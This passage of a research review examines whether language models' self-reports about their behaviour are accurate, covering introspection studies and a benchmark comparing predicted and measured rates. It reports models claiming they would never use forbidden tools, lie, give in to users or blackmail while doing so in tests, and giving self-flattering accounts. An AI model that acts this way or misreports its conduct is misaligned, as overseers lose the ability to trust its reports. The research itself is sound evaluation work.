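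That part of GPT-4o's results resembles implicit learning without explicit knowledge, although Ma and Xu emphasize the agreement between its judgments and its explanations. GPT-4o may only have recognized pairs it had seen before. This is also one result from one older model, and unlike the face task, none of the three experiments rewarded one correct answer more often than another.

The follow-up questions also came in the same conversation as the task, so the model could reread the examples and its own answers before explaining them, while the human participants had to rely on memory. Asking about the patterns in a copy of the conversation before each judgment would be a stricter test of what the model knew while choosing.

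### Dispositions trained into the weights

After training changes the weights, the model has no access to the training examples, so any description it produces of its new behaviour has to come from the changed weights.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never described the chooser as a risk-taker. Asked to describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, the models answered "risk-seeking", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. This is difficult to explain under the carry-over view, because training gradually shifted the models' choices without stating the pattern, yet the models could state it.

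*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with smaller open models. Gemma 2 9B, trained to take risks, described itself correctly every time. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained to write insecure code, described itself correctly in at least 82% of answers. Gemma 2 27B learned to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word, and was right about the word or its own aim in 56% to 72% of answers.

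A very small change to the weights was enough to produce the self-descriptions. The researchers could also reproduce them without changing the weights, by adding a single fixed pattern of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activity. Vectors taken from training on insecure code produced the risk-seeking description only about 10% of the time, so "risk-seeking" was not just the models' default answer.

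However, the effect is less impressive because it is easy to produce. A vector that makes the model more likely to output anything associated with risk could change both its choice of lottery and its answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model would then describe itself correctly without having detected anything about itself. The description would be just as useful for predicting the model's choices, but such a crude mechanism might fail when the question needs an answer longer than one word.

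### Reporting decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose whichever option had the higher total:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,x_i$$

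Each $x_i$ is the amount of an attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −40 for floor space and 70 for natural light. A flat with 0.8 of the possible space and 0.3 of the light scores −11, and a flat with 0.5 of the space and 0.6 of the light scores 22. If the flats are otherwise alike, he chooses the smaller, brighter one. The models received 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

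The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models to state them. The estimated and stated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to dislike space as to want it. When the researchers asked the pre-training versions of the models the same question, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

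A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. The models' choices followed the intended weights much more closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. So the models learned the preferences well and could report them moderately well. Training them on correct reports raised the correlations for their reports to about 0.75.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices might instead have stored the right descriptions as a side effect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that the evidence does not yet show that models monitor their internal states. But a person can say they dislike olives without monitoring any internal state at the time, and a stored description would be enough to predict choices if it stayed accurate.

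### When reports lag behind choices

The follow-up by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), is the best evidence for the carry-over view in this area. They trained open Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same kind of choices. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between their choices and the intended weights, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative correlations, meaning they tended to report the opposite of what they did.

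In a further run with the 32B model, the researchers tracked how choices and reports developed:

| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports and choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model made good choices but its reports were poor, as the carry-over view predicts. The gap then mostly closed, although no one had trained the model to report anything.

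The researchers looked for the cause in the model's layers, which process text in sequence, each working on the output of the one before. They used extra weights trained for single characters to estimate how much each layer contributed to choosing and to reporting. In models that reported well, both contributions peaked at layer 38. In models that reported badly, reporting still peaked at layer 38, but choosing peaked at layer 49. If training stores a preference in a late layer, the earlier layers that produce the report can't use it.

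An experiment on the 14B model supports this explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, the model chose well but reported its preferences badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much better. A Gemma 4 31B model that reported well also stored its preferences in early layers, but its reports had not lagged behind its choices during training.

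This gives the carry-over view a mechanism it had lacked, by which training could change choices without changing reports. The comparison with patients suggests a different mechanism, in which a fast store fails while a slow one stays healthy. The models instead had a single set of learned preferences, sometimes located where it could influence choices but not reports. The results also suggest that this gap between choices and reports should be more common in small or briefly trained models, though the largest Qwen3 model tested was 32B.

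*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) found a similar separation in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared steering vectors made from the models' own decisions in a card game and a balloon-pumping game with vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people. The vectors made from decisions strongly changed how much risk the models took but hardly affected their answers to two personality questionnaires. The vectors made from descriptions usually changed the answers but never clearly changed the risk-taking.

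This seems to conflict with Bozoukov and colleagues' result, where a vector that captured risky choices also produced the right self-description. The questionnaires may explain the difference. A vector made from decisions in one of the games kept only about 7% of its effect in the other, so it probably encoded something like "turn over more cards" rather than "take risks". A questionnaire about risky activities or general personality would not detect that. It would have been fairer to ask the model to predict how many cards it would turn over.

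### Examples and rewards

Betley, Plunkett, Bozoukov and Atkinson all trained their models to imitate examples of choices. The patients learned from payments, and developers also train models with reinforcement learning, so it matters whether reward would affect self-reports in the same way as imitation.

For a simple choice it probably would. Suppose a model takes a risky lottery with probability $p$. Let $z$ be the log-odds of that choice, which training adjusts. The average push from one training step is

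$$\Delta z_{\text{imitation}} \propto 1-p \qquad\qquad \Delta z_{\text{reward}} \propto p\,(1-p)$$

where reward means one point for the risky lottery and none for the safe one. Both push in the same direction, but reward is slower by a factor of $p$, because the model has to take the risky lottery before it can earn anything. At $p = 0.5$ reward works half as fast, and at $p = 0.05$ it works a twentieth as fast. If imitation makes a model call itself risk-seeking, reward for the same choices should eventually do so too.

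The argument is weaker when a model reasons at length before it answers. The reward then strengthens everything in a successful response, including any remarks the model makes about itself, whether or not they are true. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) is the closest test of this. It took models that already reported their own failures and trained them with rewards based only on task outcomes. Separate training runs with similar task performance could differ in how often the model disclosed a failure.

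The result shows how self-reports could become less accurate when nothing rewards accuracy, although admitting a failure is not the same as stating a preference. A direct test would repeat the experiment with Macbeth's flat, rewarding the model for each correct choice instead of showing it the answer, and ask it to report the weights at regular intervals.

### Whether models have a counterpart to working memory

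Patients' trouble with explicit learning seems to come partly from limited working memory. A language model doing a bandit task has the record of earlier presses in its prompt every time it chooses. As long as the record fits in the prompt, earlier payments stay available to the model, whereas a person can forget them.

A model may not use the information in its prompt, though. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, find its way through a small maze. Before every move, the prompt showed the whole maze, including the model's position and whether it had the key to a locked door. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

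The model lost value when it did not choose the move that best fitted its own information and preferences. Reasoning before a move reduced this estimated loss from 0.47 to 0.27, even though a program that read the model's position in the maze from its internal activity was exactly right only 13% of the time after reasoning, down from 35% before. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use its information rather than retain it.

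The size of the reduction is uncertain because the preferences were estimates. Before the model reasoned, these estimates predicted only 29% of its moves, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

A model's closest equivalent to a working memory limit may be the limit on how much it can reason before answering. Schmied and colleagues' models tried only about a quarter of ten buttons when they could not reason first. Gemma 2 2B also learned poorly when its responses were limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), but with 512 tokens it matched the trained 9B model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, calls the knowing-doing gap a memory-related problem. A model may write a correct algorithm but make mistakes carrying it out. Running the algorithm in an ordinary computer program can avoid those mistakes.

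People similarly struggle with long multiplication in their heads, and pencil and paper help them too. But patients first have trouble remembering what happened a few trials ago. A fairer comparison would give them a written list of their past choices and payments. If their scores then rose to normal, forgetting was their main problem, and a model with a complete prompt does not share it. If they still chose badly, patients and models might share a difficulty.

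Researchers could also give models the task in which Collins and colleagues' participants learned which button to press for each image. If a model that couldn't reason before answering did well with two images and badly with six, and reasoning removed the difference, its limit would at least resemble limited working memory.

Models may come closer to real forgetting on long tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that models' internal information about a game drifted as play went on, and that they gave too much weight to the earliest or latest events. Deb and Krishnan cite an earlier experiment in which models running a simulated vending machine eventually stopped behaving coherently. The researchers who ran it ruled out a full prompt as the cause.

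Any such limit would affect learning from feedback in the prompt, but it matters much less to whether a model can describe a disposition that training has put into its weights. A model doesn't need a record of past rewards to report whether it prefers risk or safety, and the small Qwen3 models misreported their preferences in short, separate conversations with almost nothing to remember.

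## Whether a model's self-report describes that model

Plunkett and colleagues trained random preferences into their models, and the models reported them moderately well, although nobody could have guessed them. Most of a model's ordinary preferences are easier to guess. If a model states that it would rather write metaphors than convert temperatures, and then chooses the metaphors, its statement may reflect self-knowledge or only general knowledge of what AI assistants are usually like. Similarly, someone who has never given a speech can predict that they will be nervous and will usually be right, because most people are.

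General knowledge about AI assistants lets a typical model describe itself accurately, but it doesn't reveal a model's unusual tendencies, which are what a developer most needs to know about. To separate this knowledge from self-knowledge, researchers have to compare a model's descriptions of itself with its descriptions of AI assistants in general. The studies in which models' ratings or rankings predicted their choices did not make this comparison.

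### Predicting how often a model will do something

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations and nine models. Six of the models were small or mid-sized: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each entered twice, once without reasoning and once with a little, for a total of twelve entries. Developers have since released stronger models.

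Each evaluation has a number of conditions, such as the subjects of an exam. The researchers measured how often a model showed a behaviour in each condition, $y_i$, and obtained a predicted rate, $\hat{y}_i$. The score is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose a model gives in to users 10% of the time on history, 30% on law and 50% on ethics. If it predicts 0%, 5% and 10%, it scores a perfect 1, because its predictions are higher for the subjects where it gives in more. Those predictions are still 25 percentage points too low on average, an error the researchers recorded separately. If it predicts 0% for all three subjects, it scores zero.

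Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain noise. With 20 questions per subject, a true rate of 30% can easily be measured as 20% or 40%. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. They dropped a model's results on an evaluation if the ceiling was below about 0.71, which means that noise accounts for more than half of the variation.

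They chose their prompts using one part of the data, wrote down 13 predictions, and then scored the rest of the data once. Nine of the predictions held exactly and one held partly.

In the simplest method, the researchers described a type of situation and asked the model how often it would act in a certain way. In another, they gave the model more information by showing it the exact test questions, one at a time, and asked how likely it was to show the behaviour on each. With both methods, they also asked about "capable AI agents in general". The last column below shows predictions of each model's rates based on the average measured behaviour of the other models, without using any model's answers to these questions.

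| Behaviour | Direct self-report | Exact items, about itself | Exact items, about AI in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating demographic groups differently | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Dropping a correct answer when a user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
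| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing the customer to a human agent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless. Showing the models the exact items helped, but the question about AI in general did about as well, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance.

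### One model's sycophancy

The fourth row, for example, shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama answered multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever it was right, a simulated user insisted that a different option was correct, and the researchers counted how often Llama gave up its answer in each subject.

Asked how often it would change its answer when a user objected, Llama said 0%, and it gave the same figure for a capable AI assistant. It said 0% for every subject, so its self-report didn't show which subjects it was more likely to give in on. When Llama could see the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20, while the average behaviour of the other models correlated with Llama's at 0.37. The other models' behaviour was therefore a better guide to which subjects Llama would give in on than Llama's own predictions.

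The final test had only 23 subjects, so either correlation could easily be off by 0.2. Llama's case is therefore too uncertain to establish the finding, though it can serve as an example.

### Whose behaviour the answers fit

Blandfort and Pawar also predicted each model's behaviour from what the other models had said about themselves after seeing the exact items. This gave a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the model's own answers. The comparison favours the other models because averaging their answers removes much of the noise, so together they could predict better even if the model's own answers were slightly more informative than those of any other single model.

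A fairer comparison checks each model's answers against every model's behaviour. On average, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's. If the answers reflected much self-knowledge, the difference should have been larger.

Reading their own records gave the models no special advantage either. After reading some of its own measured rates, a model scored 0.19 when predicting the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 from the same record. Claude may have been the better reader, so the researchers also had six models read each other's records. The models did no better with their own records (0.24) than with another model's (0.25).

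One result does suggest that a model's answers partly reflect the model itself. When models predicted how a different, named model would do on exam questions, their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). A model probably works out part of a question as it reads it, so its own difficulty with the question affects its prediction, even for another model.

The overall pattern fits the carry-over view's weakest premise, that self-reports come from a general picture of AI assistants rather than from what reward has taught the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn this picture from text about AI, though they did not test that. Later training may also contribute. Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After training, the models described themselves as more open,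 more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less from run to run.

### The self-flattering shift

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI in general changed the answer, mostly by making it more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. When models could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the exam questions, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher than AI in general from a description alone. A general habit of giving low numbers would not produce that reversal. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results.

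Models seem to estimate a frequency when asked about AI in general, but when asked about themselves they tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give 0%. In a check on six models, 72% of individual answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the question.

Denial increased when the prompt described the bad behaviour more explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would pick answers that earned more points 75% of the time on average. When the prompt explained that this meant choosing an answer it believed was wrong, the prediction fell to zero.

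The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one, however. When models were asked about picking the high-scoring wrong answer, their direct self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but it didn't make individual predictions more accurate. The typical error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points for the self-reports and 27 for the general question.

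Models may sometimes deny behaviour they know about. When asked formally about forbidden tools, Llama 4 Maverick answered 0% for all 23 conditions. When the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time, it gave a figure above 0% for nine conditions, and its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The same wording failed on the other models the researchers tried. A method that let models admit to behaviour indirectly, by saying only how many items on a list applied to them, also found nothing.

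### Larger models

These results don't establish that more capable models describe themselves more accurately. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the frontier models' direct self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The plausible range runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement remains possible. Across the twelve entries, higher exam scores tended to accompany better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but twelve entries are too few to rule out chance.

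When shown the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. Frontier models did just as well when asked about AI in general, and their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The limited improvement seems to have come from a better understanding of the questions and of AI assistants.

### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge, a developer could try to teach it to them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions about behaviour. They focused on how far a model's answers depended on wording. If a model endorses a behaviour 80% of the time when "yes" means endorsing it, and 55% of the time when "no" does, the gap is 25 percentage points. These gaps differ widely between models, so general knowledge of AI helps little in predicting them.

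After training, the researchers tested the models on new topics and measured their behaviour again.

| Model | Self-report and behaviour before training | New self-report and new behaviour | New self-report and old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
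| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their own behaviour better, but the training also changed that behaviour, because the same weights produce both the predictions and the behaviour. A developer who trains a model on a record of its own behaviour may therefore get a good description of the model as it was before the training. Repeating the process with a new record helps only if the behaviour changes less each time.

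Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as their example of a model whose self-reports partly describe its behaviour before training. Their figures support this better for Qwen, whose self-reports matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed most, but its self-reports matched the new behaviour better, as if training had changed both together.

The improvement didn't spread far. Llama's self-reports about treating demographic groups differently became more accurate, with the correlation rising by 0.22. But training also made Llama behave more like other models, so its behaviour was easier for anyone to predict. The correlation with other models' average behaviour rose by 0.13, leaving about 0.09 that might be self-knowledge. The trained models' self-reports about exam performance and sycophancy didn't consistently become more accurate.

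Another kind of training taught models to predict features of their next response to a prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its direct self-reports about general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. A model's ability to predict a single response seems to be separate from its ability to accurately report how often it behaves in a certain way.

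### Knowledge of single decisions

Research on single decisions is slightly more favourable to self-reports. In the usual test, which Felix Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers train a model to predict its own behaviour and train a second model on the same data to predict the first. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

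Results conflict on whether models predict their own behavior better than other models do. Binder and colleagues found that they do in some of their experiments. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, other researchers argue that models are better at predicting similar models and that a model is most similar to itself, which would explain the advantage without introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

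Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage without any special training. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make a decision and explain it. For example, a model might judge whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. If $A$ is their accuracy, the value of the explanation is

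$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so $G$ is 0.30. For the leading models in each family, $G$ averaged between 0.30 and 0.36. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision, $G$ fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family.

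The explanations seem to contain some information specific to the model giving them, but not much. Another model's explanation of its own, identical decision provided between 88% and 95% of the value. Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

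### Where the test may be unfair

The comparison with AI in general can only detect self-knowledge if models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own from the correlation with other models' average behaviour, $r_{\text{pool}}$, and the noise ceiling, $c$:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.85, the share is about 0.05. The researchers estimated it at about 0.04 for the exam questions and 0.10 for picking high-scoring wrong answers. On these evaluations, a model with perfect self-knowledge would give almost the same answers as a well-informed outsider, so a tie between the model and the outsider isn't evidence for or against the model knowing itself.

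The low scores still matter because the models' self-reports missed even what the models had in common. Other models' behaviour predicted exam performance at 0.83, but direct self-reports predicted it at only 0.06. This may be partly because predicting an exam score requires predicting which answers are correct as well as which answers the model would give.

The model-specific share was largest, at about 0.97, for breaking the airline's rules. Self-predictions with the exact items did better than predictions about AI in general for this behavior and for passing customers to a human agent. We would expect self-knowledge to show in these two behaviors, but each correlation rests on only seven conditions, so chance alone can produce values up to about 0.75. Other models' self-predictions also did about as well as the model's own, or better.

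The airline task was also hard to forecast. The model could see only the start of a conversation that might take 40 steps, during which the customer kept pressing and the model could change a database. Even someone who knows their own character well might be unable to predict, from a customer's first email, whether they would eventually give in. A low score on such tasks could reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange.

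This excuse doesn't apply to every task with AI agents. In the blackmail evaluation, the models saw the whole scenario, including every email, and mostly predicted that they would never do anything harmful. The seven entries with enough variation to score acted harmfully about a third of the time.

Another weakness of the scoring is that it excludes the best-behaved models. Every model said that it would never use a forbidden tool, and in the final test GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, never did. The researchers had to leave these results out because a correlation can't be calculated without variation. The remaining entries gave the same assurance but used a forbidden tool about 42% of the time, so a user could not have told from the answer whether a model would use one.

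The test on demographic groups, where models made yes-or-no decisions about loans, parole and the like, is probably the fairest, because the model-specific share was large (0.76) and the models could see everything the decision depended on. Self-predictions and predictions about AI in general both scored 0.26. After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour already predicted, self-predictions still correlated with behaviour at 0.15. This may reflect a little self-knowledge, but a careful reading of the questions could also produce it.

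All of this concerns how often models behave in certain ways, many of which they have been taught to condemn. Preferences between harmless tasks may be easier to report. Researchers could test this by repeating Nahum and colleagues' experiment and also asking each model how much a typical AI assistant would want to do each task. If those ratings predicted the model's choices as well as its ratings of its own preferences did, its self-ratings would show little self-knowledge.

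### Comparing models with each other

Self-reports can also fail by ranking models in the wrong order. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The models rated statements about the advice they tend to give, such as telling people to think before acting. They then advised users in over 2,000 dilemmas based on those statements. In one, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland without checking their savings or work schedule, and Grok 4 told them to book it.

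Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

That last contrast is weaker than it sounds because the comparison used only dilemmas that divided human judges, where the impulsive option had a good deal to recommend it. A generally cautious adviser could choose the impulsive option in 55% of those cases. The midpoint of a rating scale is also a different standard from an even split between two options.

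For some traits, the more strongly a single model agreed with a statement, the less its advice followed it. The choice of dilemmas might contribute to this, because if nearly everyone accepts a principle, people will be divided only over the cases where it is least convincing. Taubenfeld and colleagues read the negative trends as a sign that self-reports don't predict advice, and warn against treating the trends as a stable reversal.

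Other studies have found that some models' self-reports run opposite to their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found a correlation of −0.73 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-reports about honesty and its behaviour in the same conversation. Some of the models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted that they would resist users best on the subjects where they gave in most. A reliable reversal would still be useful, since a researcher could invert the self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar tried this and improved some predictions of sycophancy, but made most other predictions slightly worse.

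### Altruism and implicit associations

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on three measures of altruism. The models rated their agreement with 15 statements about their values and advice. They made forced choices between a selfish and a generous option, usually as advice to a friend. They also sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "self-interest" or "other-interest".

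Self-reports correlated with the choices at 0.36, and the word-sorting scores at 0.22. Neither correlation was statistically significant. With 24 models, the true correlation for self-reports could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.66, so self-reports could be anything from useless to fairly good predictors of the choices.

Andric also concludes that models overstate their altruism, because they scored 77.5% on self-report and 65.6% on behavior. But the first figure is an average agreement rating converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and the second is the share of choices that were generous. Mostly agreeing with statements about kindness is not the same as predicting a generous choice 77.5% of the time. Some of the choices were also poor tests of altruism, such as whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help.

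The word-sorting task is a version of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study attitudes that people may not report. In the human version, people sort words as fast as they can, and the test compares their speed when different categories share a key. If someone is quicker when "self" shares a key with pleasant words, psychologists infer that the two are linked in that person's mind. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric scored the sorting itself:

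$$\text{bias} = P(\text{other} \mid \text{positive word}) + P(\text{self} \mid \text{negative word}) - 1$$

A model that puts 95% of the positive words under "other-interest" and 90% of the negative ones under "self-interest" scores 0.85. The average score was 0.87. This is unsurprising, because "generous" means concerned with others and "greedy" means concerned with oneself. The task is closer to a vocabulary test than to a measure of hidden attitudes, and Andric acknowledges that it measures openly expressed associations between meanings.

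Even the human test detects only an existing association, however the person learned it, so it does not measure implicit learning. Someone could form the association by reading a sentence and consciously believing it. Unlike the face task, word sorting involves no reward, and it does not show how the models learned their associations. The weak correlation of 0.22 is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that the models' choices reflect implicit learning.

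The same applies to other association tests on models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that four models tended to pair positive words with their own names. Reward during training or favourable text about those models might have caused this. To find out whether reward can create such a link, researchers could take a model with no preference between two invented names, reward it slightly more often for choosing one, and then see which name it pairs with positive words.
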